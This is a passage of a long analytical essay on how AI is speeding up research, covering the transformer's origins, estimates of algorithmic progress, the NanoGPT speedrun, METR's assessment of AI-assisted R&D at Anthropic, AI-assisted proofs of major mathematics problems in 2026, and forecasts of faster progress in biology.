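By 2016 the leading translation systems used LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a sentence one word at a time and keep a running summary. Each step must wait for the last, so LSTMs make poor use of chips that can do thousands of calculations at once. Other researchers had added attention in 2014, a calculation that lets a network look back over all the words and give more weight to the relevant ones. The Google team dropped the running summary and kept attention. A transformer compares every word with every other word at the same time, so it trains much faster. After three and a half days of training on eight chips, it translated English into German and French better than any single earlier system.

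The transformer's inventors expected it to be useful for more than translation. In their 2017 paper, they also tested it on analysing grammar and said they planned to try it on images, audio and video. In the same month, seven of the eight published another paper about a single network that could translate, recognise speech and describe pictures. But the first paper does not mention the use that made the transformer famous, which was predicting text. In 2018 OpenAI trained one to predict the next word in thousands of books, and found that with a little extra training it did well on many different language tests. Larger versions later did well without the extra training. The inventors foresaw far more than Bell Labs' lawyers did with the laser, but not that predicting text would lead to a general-purpose system.

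Chance played some part in the transformer's development. Steven Levy reported in *Wired* in 2024 that Noam Shazeer, whose work greatly improved the results, joined the project after overhearing colleagues discuss it as he walked down a corridor. But a month before the transformer paper appeared, researchers at Facebook had published a translation system that used a different kind of network and also did not process text one word at a time. As with the telephone, several groups were working on the same problem with the same knowledge, so someone else would probably soon have found something similar.

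### How much of the gain came from two changes

Researchers measure improvements in training methods by how much computation they save. If an old method needs 1,000 units of computation to reach some level of performance and a new one needs 10, the gain is a hundredfold. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better methods produced a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

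Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the ideas responsible. They trained small networks with and without particular changes, compared LSTMs with transformers at several sizes, and extrapolated the trends to the scale of 2023 models. They could account for a gain of about 3,360 times. Because the gains multiply, the table gives each one's share on a logarithmic scale.

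| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All the other changes they included | 2.6-fold | 12% |

Most of the other changes they tested saved less than half the computation on their own, and the gains were smaller when the changes were combined. In one set of tests, multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold total gain, but the changes together gave a 7.9-fold gain.

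The transformer's share is so large because its advantage grows with scale. A transformer with all the later refinements was about eight times as efficient as an LSTM at the low level of performance that the smallest models reached, and 29 times as efficient at a higher level. This supports the importance claim, since an idea that looks modest in a small-scale test may matter a great deal. Gundlach and colleagues add that some ideas might make small models worse and large ones better. Researchers would need a lot of computing power as well as good judgement to find such ideas.

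The same effect can make discovery look steadier than it is. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, are about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers at any scale. When Gundlach and colleagues compared them with LSTMs, the models' efficiency seemed to grow 63% a year, but only because companies trained them with more computation. Compared with ordinary transformers, their efficiency did not grow at all. A smooth curve of past progress may partly reflect one 2017 discovery, the transformer, becoming more valuable as companies spent more, so it is weak evidence that new discoveries will keep coming at the same rate.

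The exact shares are uncertain. The largest network in the experiments had only 29 million adjustable connections, so the figures for 2023 rely on a long extrapolation, and a small error in the LSTM trend would change them a lot. Researchers have also put less work into tuning large LSTMs than large transformers. The study's total is lower than the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5, and the gap might come from better data and many small improvements that the study did not measure. But even if small improvements explain the whole gap, the two big changes would still make up about 72% of the 22,000-fold gain.

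### Small improvements to one small model

The NanoGPT speedrun gives the opposite impression. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold gain. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, classified the records by how hard the ideas were to think of. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as updating a software library or adjusting a setting, made training about 21 times faster. Deeper ideas contributed the remaining factor of about 1.5. METR counted only one breakthrough, a method called Muon for adjusting a network's connections during training, which companies later used in much larger models.

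These results fit with Gundlach's because the contestants started with a transformer, so they already had the most valuable idea. Many of their steps were also easy only because someone else had done the hard part. For example, one contestant gained 30% by switching to a new library for calculating attention, which had taken sophisticated engineering to write. Ideas that contestants imported directly from elsewhere brought a 6.7-fold gain, compared with 1.6-fold for those they invented. It is therefore plausible that the field has advanced through a few large ideas, each followed by years of small improvements.

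The small improvements have been fairly predictable in total, even though contestants could not tell which ones would work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that, by the time the gain had reached 33-fold, METR put the average human effort at roughly 16 hours for each 1% of extra speed, an estimate it considers very uncertain. At that rate, the whole gain took about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of one person's work. Most of that time went on ideas that failed.

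A change of approach can also change the pace of progress for everyone. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that performance jumped when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and then improved two to three times as fast as before. However, companies changed several things in the same few months, and one of Epoch's four measures showed no acceleration.

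### Research taste in forecasting models

Research taste is skill at choosing problems and experiments that will prove worthwhile, as distinct from skill at carrying the experiments out. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* defines a "superhuman coder" as a system that can program AI experiments much faster than a company's best engineer, but the definition does not require the system to be good at thinking of experiments or deciding which to run first.

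The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the group behind AI 2027, makes taste one of the quantities that determine how fast AI improves. Coding work and computing power together set the number of experiments a company can run, and taste sets how much it learns from each. In simplified form:

research effort = experiments run × average value of an experiment

If AI lets a company run three times as many experiments and its better taste doubles their average value, research effort rises sixfold. Progress rises by less, because in the model each further improvement takes more effort to find than the last. But the improved AI may also have better taste, which raises research effort again. The forecasts depend heavily on how quickly taste improves as AI becomes more capable, and nobody has measured this well.

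Other forecasters who reason similarly get very wide ranges. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes a fixed amount of computing power for experiments, and estimates that fully automating AI research would at first make progress in AI software 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. Researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* guessed that it would make AI progress 2 to 20 times as fast. They thought AI could get much more out of each experiment by designing it better and spotting bugs early, but companies would still have to wait for experiments to run.

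### How far taste can go

Taste can help only as far as the available information allows anyone to foresee which experiments will succeed. Suppose a company has 1,000 possible experiments, of which ten will succeed. If it chooses at random, it will run about 100 experiments for each success. With perfect foresight, it would need only one. But if everything known about the field can only narrow the candidates to 200 that include all ten, even the best possible judge will run about 20 experiments for each success. That is five times better than choosing at random, and more intelligence cannot improve on it without new information. Once AI judges that well, a company can get more successes only by running more experiments, and computing power limits how many it can run.

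Nobody knows how high the ceiling on research taste is. A better theory or a small preliminary test raises it by helping researchers tell good ideas from bad ones. The model described earlier learned from past AI experiments to pick the better of two ideas 77% of the time, which suggests that results in this field are partly predictable. But when an idea shows its value only at large scale, a small test provides little evidence of it, so taste may help least with the largest advances.

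In August 2026 the AI company Prime Intellect published *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, a direct test of how much ability matters. Eighteen AI models worked without human help or internet access, for up to about eight days at a time, on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of minutes. They started from a program that needed 3,290 steps; the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap, while Claude Opus 5 closed 54% and GPT-5.5 closed 8%.

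Giving each model the same number of experiments barely changed their order, so success depended on more than the number of attempts. Most of the models proposed similar ideas, but the weaker ones rejected an idea after one bad run or after a failure caused by their own programming errors. The stronger ones repeated tests with borderline results and retried failed ideas after the rest of the program had changed. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that were harmful separately but helpful together. More capable models therefore got more out of each experiment. Luck still mattered, since two runs of the same model typically ended up about 43 steps apart after 100 experiments.

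None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect does not know whether this was because of the models or the contest. The standard is hard to meet, since people had produced only one breakthrough in 77 records. METR likewise found nothing deep in the four speedrun records that credited AI systems, but it thought they were much like recent human records and too few to support a conclusion. In one of the four, the AI had noticed that the program was silently ignoring a setting, which human contestants had missed for months.

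### The speed-up at Anthropic

The speedrun is a small contest, and METR (2026) points out that reports of AI helping with such problems are biased towards successes. A better test is whether a whole company now improves its AI faster. From August to October 2026, METR staff examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on an index that combines many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

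Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. This would mean that AI's contribution alone had made progress about 1.8 times as fast. It did so mostly by assisting people. In September, Anthropic estimated from its own models' ratings that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. An AI can lead a piece of work without contributing its most important idea. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's conclusion by saying that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own".

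The result surprised some specialists. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But METR's figure is very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by a true value of 1.3 or 3. Different analyses of the tests give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow, which would make its recent progress look faster.

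Employees using the most capable internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, but a twelvefold gain for individuals is consistent with a twofold gain for the company. If AI makes 55% of the research process 12 times faster and the other 45% takes as long as before, perhaps because people are waiting for experiments, the whole process takes half as long. Even if the 55% took no time at all, the whole process would be only about 2.2 times as fast. However, METR saw no evidence that limited computing power for experiments, or anything else, would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, though it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and was not confident.

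Even a modest speed-up counts against the rate claim. If METR is right about the cause, people using a more capable tool made progress faster than they otherwise would have, even though nobody could have listed the improvements in advance. But the index consists mainly of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress on other kinds of work may be slower. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the speed-up came from many small improvements or a few large ideas.

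One year is also too short to show whether AI will find something as important as the transformer. If such ideas arrive at random, on average once a decade, the chance of seeing none in a given year is about 90%. If AI doubled the rate, the chance would still be about 82%. A year without such an idea is therefore almost no evidence about whether AI has made one more likely, and the general speed-up does not show that it has.

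### Whether good problems have to come from the world

Faster progress on tests might also fail to carry over to the work people care about. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automating AI research will not quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that once people make a measure their target, it stops being a good measure. His argument has three steps:

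1. AI systems get good at what they can practise.
2. For most valuable work, AI companies have descriptions and advice but no record of people doing the work and finding out what succeeded.
3. Such records come only from slow, expensive contact with the world.

Programming is the main exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. Text about managing a company or designing a drone for the front line in Ukraine only describes the work. Reed compares training a language model for such work to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. An AI that improved itself inside a data centre would get ever higher scores but might be useless outside. Test scores can mislead even in programming. According to METR's *Notes*, the people who maintain software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard set of tests.

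Reed's argument would apply even if every discovery were foreseeable to someone with the right data, so it does not depend on luck. It concerns where problems come from more than how well AI solves them, and he discusses several ways that AI might get around the shortage.

Reed argues that even if AI could learn from far fewer examples than it does now, this would not help when there are no relevant examples. AI might also practise in simulations, but a simulation has to include the right answers, and some of these do not exist yet. For example, nobody knows how much customers will want a new product until they can buy it, a point he takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. His argument is convincing for products and politics, but much less so for mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, and for parts of engineering where the physics is well understood. How much the lack of examples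 limits AI-driven progress therefore depends on how many important problems are like those in mathematics.

AI companies also have contact with the outside world, since their customers bring them real problems every day and the companies can learn from what works. Reed could fairly say that this is his point, because he expects AI to improve through use. But one system can work for millions of people at once and learn from all of them, so the process is faster than his picture of an isolated data centre suggests.

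The most serious reply is that AI could learn on the job, as a new employee does, without having practised everything beforehand. Reed doubts that automated researchers could develop a good enough method of learning without a wide range of real problems to test it on. The transformer is a partial counterexample. Its inventors judged it mainly by how well it translated two pairs of languages, but it later proved a good way of learning to program, answer medical questions and predict the shapes of proteins, none of which they had needed to test it on. But each of these uses required data that people had collected by writing programs, treating patients or measuring proteins. The protein data alone took biologists about fifty years to collect.

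## Mathematics in 2026: famous problems solved by AI

Reed's doubts about automated research are least convincing in mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which proposed a limit on how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. By the end of November AI had solved hundreds of open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous of them. A run like this should almost never happen if nothing makes breakthroughs more likely.

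### What the Riemann hypothesis states

Prime numbers seem to turn up irregularly, but a simple formula accurately predicts how many there are up to a given number. For the first trillion whole numbers, it predicts about 37.6 billion primes and is off by only 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem* (2026).

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked these errors to what mathematicians now call the zeta function. For s greater than 1 it is

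ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and it extends to almost all complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The errors in the prime formula depend on where this function equals zero. It does so at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann conjectured that every other zero has a real part of exactly ½.

If Riemann was right, the error in estimating the number of primes up to x is never more than about (√x × ln x)/(8π), which is 1.1 million when x is a trillion. A zero with a real part of ¾ would allow errors of roughly x^(3/4), or a billion for the same x. Mathematicians had long assumed that the hypothesis was true and had proved many theorems that depend on it.

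### How Alpöge and Claude divided the work

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which he had worked out with the company's model Claude in about six weeks. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* says he built on a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who had proved a similar statement in a branch of mathematics where polynomials take the place of whole numbers.

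To show that a curve has few points of some kind, Stepanov constructed a function that is zero at each of them with multiplicity m, meaning that its first m − 1 derivatives are zero there too. If the function can have at most D zeros, counted with multiplicity, then there are at most D/m points, so a high multiplicity gives a tight limit. But the method relies on derivatives, which are not defined for whole numbers.

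Alpöge looked for a substitute and steered the work towards theta lifts, which transform one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift in a chain substitutes for one more degree of multiplicity. Claude proposed a chain of about √X lifts for a sum over the primes up to X, or a million lifts when X is a trillion. Alpöge expected this step to astonish other mathematicians. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end and admitted that he had not mastered some of the mathematics it used.

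*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) explains the remaining steps. The chain of lifts puts an upper limit on a weighted sum over the primes. A zero with real part above ½ would contradict that limit, so there are none. The zeta function's symmetry then rules out nontrivial zeros with real part below ½.

The mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in Not Boring's *Weekly Dose of Optimism #221*, called the pair "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse". Nobody has tested how either would have done alone with the same time and computing power, so the proof is more evidence about people working with AI than about AI by itself.

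### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, instead of publishing an ordinary paper. The proof is 17 million lines long. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks that is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

Lean can confirm that an argument proves the statement at the top of a file, but not that this statement is the famous problem. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks that volunteers made for this reason. Experts had already vetted the wording of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the library's wording exactly. Several independently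 written programs accepted the proof, including two that have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof. The communities certified the result the day after its release.

The last of these checks was quick. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that when Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran two of the programs, one accepted the proof in about three minutes and the other in 28. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, separately confirmed the proof, along with a broader version of the hypothesis that covers a family of related functions. On 25 November, other Anthropic staff, also working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. It passed Rubinstein's checks the next day.

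### Other problems solved that autumn

In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Its AI agents had shown that the equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. That day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted papers on the same kind of breakdown.

On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) counts 372 in *The Mathocalypse*, while Williams gives 706. One result proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems no practical algorithm can approximate the answer even slightly better than the standard method does. Another proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, that the real parts of the zeros are all below some fixed number less than 1. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician quoted in Hindustan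 Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, had never expected to see it proved in his lifetime.

Three days after Alpöge's release, Anthropic and then OpenAI published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about two similar-looking calculations. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can work out the determinant of a large matrix quickly. The conjecture says that no method built from additions and multiplications can do the same for the permanent. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the bounds. For an n×n matrix, Anthropic proved that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as

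exp(c × (log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c × (log n)^(1/3))

for some constant c. The power of n on the right keeps rising as n grows, so the count eventually exceeds every fixed power such as n² or n¹⁰⁰. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which makes it slightly weaker. Both are far below the roughly 2ⁿ steps of the best known method, so the true difficulty of the permanent is still unknown. Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, called VP ≠ VNP the most important result in his field this year, at least for now.

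The next day OpenAI published solutions to what the optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts called the two big open problems in her subject. Both concern linear programming, which means finding the best plan within limits on, say, labour and materials. One solution is an algorithm whose number of arithmetic steps depends on how many quantities and limits there are, but not on how many digits the numbers have. The other disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a fairly short path of edges always connects any two corners of a many-dimensional polyhedron. The simplex method, the most widely taught method for linear programming, moves from corner to corner along edges, so it cannot always be fast if some paths have to be long.

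Earlier in November, the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. It implies that a quantum computer usually cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. According to The Quantum Insider, the company's system found the proof on the third day of a run.

### What the search involved

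The most detailed account of such a search is Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), which describes a failed attempt on the Riemann hypothesis. That summer, a staff member who was not a mathematician told an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When told to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's arguments. Two of the copies developed the main ideas, and 13 others contributed to them. Another 30 tried to find new ideas and failed, and the rest checked the arguments or helped write the paper. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens (word fragments).

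The result was a theorem that nobody had requested. Mathematicians had already proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie where Riemann conjectured, and Claude raised this to 67.2% by combining a recent series of papers with one from 2000. The ingredients had therefore been available for some time, as they had for many overdue inventions.

Luck clearly played a part in this, since most attempts failed and the success was a by-product. The success was also a poor guide to what came next. Anthropic did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard told TechSpot that there was "no pathway" from them to the hypothesis itself. He may well have been right about those techniques, since Alpöge's proof took a different route, but that proof arrived only about three months later.

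Much less is public about the search behind the November proof. Alpöge's timeline lists the steps that worked, from 6 October to 16 November, but not the number of failures or the computing power used. He also wrote that he had recognised an argument published by OpenAI as a version of Stepanov's without the multiplicity. So one AI result may have helped lead to another, although it was Alpöge who noticed the connection.

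The key ideas are hard to classify as either new or recombined. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, said that the Riemann proof seems to draw on the full power of modern work in two large areas of number theory. That suggests recombination on a very large scale, but the chain of √X lifts appears to be new. The Unique Games proof rests on a strange recursive code, a way of representing data with built-in redundancy, that Dana Moshkovitz had never seen, although she had worked on the conjecture for much of her career. In an earlier case, described in Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics prompted ChatGPT, which solved a problem of Erdős's by a method no person had thought of.

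### Why chance alone explains this poorly

Any period can look remarkable if its successes are picked afterwards, so a list of problems drawn up beforehand is a fairer test. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for solving seven problems. Over the next 26 years mathematicians solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. Then two more, Navier–Stokes and Riemann, were solved within three months.

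If solutions came at random at the old rate of one every 26 years, the chance of two or more in a particular three-month period would be about 1 in 22,000. That exaggerates the surprise, because these three months were singled out in hindsight. The chance of two solutions coming that close together at some point in 26 years is about 1%. The old rate is also uncertain, because it is based on a single success. If the true rate were three times as high, the chance would be about 8%. But these calculations leave out the other problems that AI solved in the same few months, several of which had been open for decades.

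The timing of the announcements makes the burst of results look slightly more concentrated than it was. OpenAI saved up results and released them together, and it published its proof of VP ≠ VNP hours after Anthropic published its own, perhaps in response. Companies also publicise successes more than failures, so outsiders can't work out how often their attempts succeed.

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had written it without AI and shown it to other mathematicians months before. They are still checking it. If it is correct, the hypothesis would soon have been proved without AI, much as the telephone would soon have been invented without Bell. The most famous case would then be weaker evidence for what AI adds, but Masullo's proof would not account for hundreds of other solutions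 that autumn.

More capable AI is the obvious explanation, and it could have raised the number of serious attempts, the share that succeeded, or both. The August record shows a very large number of attempts, but earlier models could also have made millions of attempts at these problems and would probably have kept failing. Without figures for the later searches, nobody can say how much each effect contributed, but the rate claim fails in either case.

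The pace may not last, because AI could soon run short of problems that are ready to be solved. New theorems could prevent this by making more problems solvable, as the quasi-Riemann result may have done.

### Named targets and cheap checks

All of these problems were checkable, meaning that people can test a proposed solution quickly and reliably. In the earlier calculation about drug candidates, replacing a fairly weak test with a perfect one would raise the chance that the candidate chosen from 1,000 is good enough, from 3% to 74%. A proof checker is a very nearly perfect test of whether a proof is valid, so mathematicians can search through an enormous number of proofs and safely discard those that fail.

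AI is also making it possible to check more of mathematics by computer. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Claude took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a job that people had expected to take years. But no program like Lean can check whether a drug or a government policy will work.

Long before AI solved these problems, mathematicians had agreed that they were important. So although the proofs are strong evidence against the rate claim, they are almost no evidence against the importance claim. The proofs also show that a search for a distant, named goal can succeed, at least when it can build on 150 years of partial results.

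In Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), Sutherland took the August theorem as a sign that AI could do "interesting mathematical research, as opposed to just solving specific problems" that people give it. Claude found that theorem without anyone asking for it. But it was improving a percentage that specialists had been raising for decades, so it did not have to discover that the question was worth asking.

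### Proofs that nobody yet understands

On 11 September 2026, before most of these results, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a statement called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but argued that companies were harming mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. They said that solving a problem is only a proxy for the real aim, understanding.

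Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University made a similar point about an earlier AI result, a counterexample to a well-known conjecture about polynomials. In Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, he imagines Moses coming down the mountain with a tablet that says cancer can be cured, news that would be of little use without the cure. Tao had explained in March that mathematicians value the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas.

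The autumn's results support this worry, at least for now. Maynard noted that no human fully understands the Riemann proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. Its second draft is 265 pages long and still relies on 13 statements that it does not fully prove. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper so badly written that she could not read it without AI. Akshay Venkatesh, another Fields medallist, warns in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that mathematicians risk losing direct experience of understanding.

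This may be temporary. Experts already understand the Aaronson–Ambainis proof, and the Riemann proof shrank to a small fraction of its length within five days. When Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's model Astra about one part of the Unique Games argument, it combined claims from across the paper into a clear statement. Some benefits also don't depend on understanding the proofs, since every result that assumed the Riemann hypothesis became a full theorem on the day the Riemann proof passed its checks.

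The medallists accept that AI is solving problems but question how much a solved problem is worth. Their objection doesn't support the rate claim. It does mean that the count of solved problems could rise much faster than the kind of mathematical knowledge mathematicians care about, in which case a forecaster who relied on the count would overstate progress.

### Whether AI has changed a paradigm

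In *Quo Vadis*, an August survey of AI in science, Jedlička (2026) concluded that AI had not produced discoveries comparable to the most transformative in the history of science, and that its greatest successes had come on specific problems within frameworks people had already established. He wrote this before the results on Navier–Stokes, Unique Games, Riemann and VP ≠ VNP.

Those results count against part of his argument. He argued that great discoveries have usually depended on deep theory and on connections between distant fields, and the Riemann proof has both. But they do not overturn his conclusion. All these problems were well defined, mathematicians already believed that the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP were true, and Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis. None of the proofs has yet changed how mathematicians think about their subject, let alone how scientists think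 about nature.

The line between solving a problem and changing a framework is less sharp than Jedlička suggests, however. Around 1830 Évariste Galois worked on an existing problem, determining which polynomial equations can be solved by a formula using only arithmetic and roots. His answer depended on groups, a way of describing symmetry that is now basic to mathematics and physics. Few people understood it in his lifetime, and his main paper did not appear until 1846, 14 years after his death. The chain of theta lifts or the code in the Unique Games proof might be an idea of this kind, or it might have no use beyond the proof it came from. Mathematicians will have to understand the proofs before they can tell.

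## A century of progress in a decade: how forecasts handle chance

*Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. Two years later, AI solved its first Millennium Prize problem. A computer can check a proof in minutes, but biologists have to wait for cells to grow and for patients to get better or worse, so the forecast needs assumptions about experiments as well as about AI.

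### Why Amodei expected biology to go ten times faster

The forecast period begins only if and when someone builds what Amodei calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning many copies of a system that outperforms leading experts and can direct laboratory work. He thought this could happen as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, often a tool for measuring or altering living things, and that these discoveries drive more than half of all progress in the field. CRISPR gene editing is one of his examples. If AI made such discoveries ten times as often, it would make 50 to 100 of them in 5 to 10 years.

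Amodei's first reason for expecting this is that the same few people often make several major discoveries, which suggests skill more than random search. A rough calculation supports him. If 100,000 biologists had equal chances at 50 discoveries, the chance that any of them would make two or more would be only about 1%. Repeat discoverers are therefore strong evidence that scientists' chances are unequal, but weaker evidence that intelligence is the reason, because some scientists also have bigger laboratories, more money and better students.

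He also argues that many discoveries came late. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. CRISPR therefore looks like the kind of overdue invention that AI might bring forward, but nobody knows how many other curiosities from the 1980s a clever researcher could have studied for years without finding a use for them.

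Amodei points out that successful projects often looked unpromising at first, and takes this to mean that ingenuity matters more than money. The same observation also supports the importance claim, since experts evidently could not tell which projects would succeed, and an AI that shared their judgement would pass over the same ones.

Finally, he thinks most of these discoveries do not depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once. Because some do depend on earlier ones, and experiments take time and need repeating, he predicts a tenfold speed-up and is "very skeptical" that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year.

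Clinical trials are the most obvious obstacle. Amodei blames much of their slowness on drugs that barely work, which need large studies to show any benefit. He has a point, because the number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect. A drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. But a stronger drug does not always make a trial faster. Researchers testing whether a drug prevents Alzheimer's disease still have to wait to see who develops the disease. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, criticises Amodei's later guess that trials might take one year, and argues that a lack of intelligence is rarely the main barrier.

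### What Amodei has said since

In January 2025 Amodei repeated the forecast at Davos and added that AI would probably be better than all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. According to Observer's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Believes A.I. Could Double Human Lifespans* (2025), he expected the physical world and human institutions to hold progress back the most.

He was more cautious in June 2026, when Anthropic launched a version of Claude for scientists. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«كلود للبحث العلمي» نموذج مطور لتسريع الأبحاث الطبية واكتشاف الأدوية* reports that he did not expect the compression within two years, and said it "may" come in a decade. He largely agreed with the chemist Derek Lowe, a prominent sceptic, that living things are far more complicated than computer chips. "I can't be confident, because we don't know the future, but I'm optimistic," he said, quoted in Buntz's *Anthropic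 says Claude can run science experiments now* (2026). In July he told the medical news site STAT that AI was not yet producing ten years of progress a year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*.

He was less cautious on 10 November, when he said in a video for investors, shortly before Anthropic's shares went on sale, that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade (Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’*). This claim is bolder than the essay's, because the tenfold figure there was for discoveries. To make a disease a relic, companies also have to get treatments through trials and doctors have to give them to patients.

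Drug executives objected to the prediction. In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'*, Kalinic quotes Dave Ricks, the head of Eli Lilly, who thought it unlikely to come true because proof in human patients takes so long. Jeff Leiden of Vertex Pharmaceuticals said his company had tried about 50 AI firms on some 10,000 compounds and none had produced a working drug on its own. Leiden's experience with past AI is limited evidence about better systems. Ricks's objection is harder to answer. By one count in the same article, the 20 most recently approved drugs took an average of 14 years from their first human test to approval. At that speed, a drug that entered trials on the day of Amodei's video would be approved in 2040. Amodei's October 2024 forecast about discoveries could therefore come true even if his November 2026 forecast fails.

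### Research effort and research productivity

Economists often describe long-run growth with a simple product:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

Effort is the effective number of researchers, and productivity is the percentage growth each produces. If 1,000 researchers improve a technology by 2% a year, each contributes 0.002%. If productivity halves, the same growth takes 2,000 researchers.

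Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured research effort and research productivity for a range of industries, products and firms. Effort had risen substantially nearly everywhere, while productivity had fallen sharply. Doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found that research productivity across the American economy halves about every 13 years, so research effort has to double in that time just to keep growth steady. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews this and other evidence and reaches much the same conclusion.

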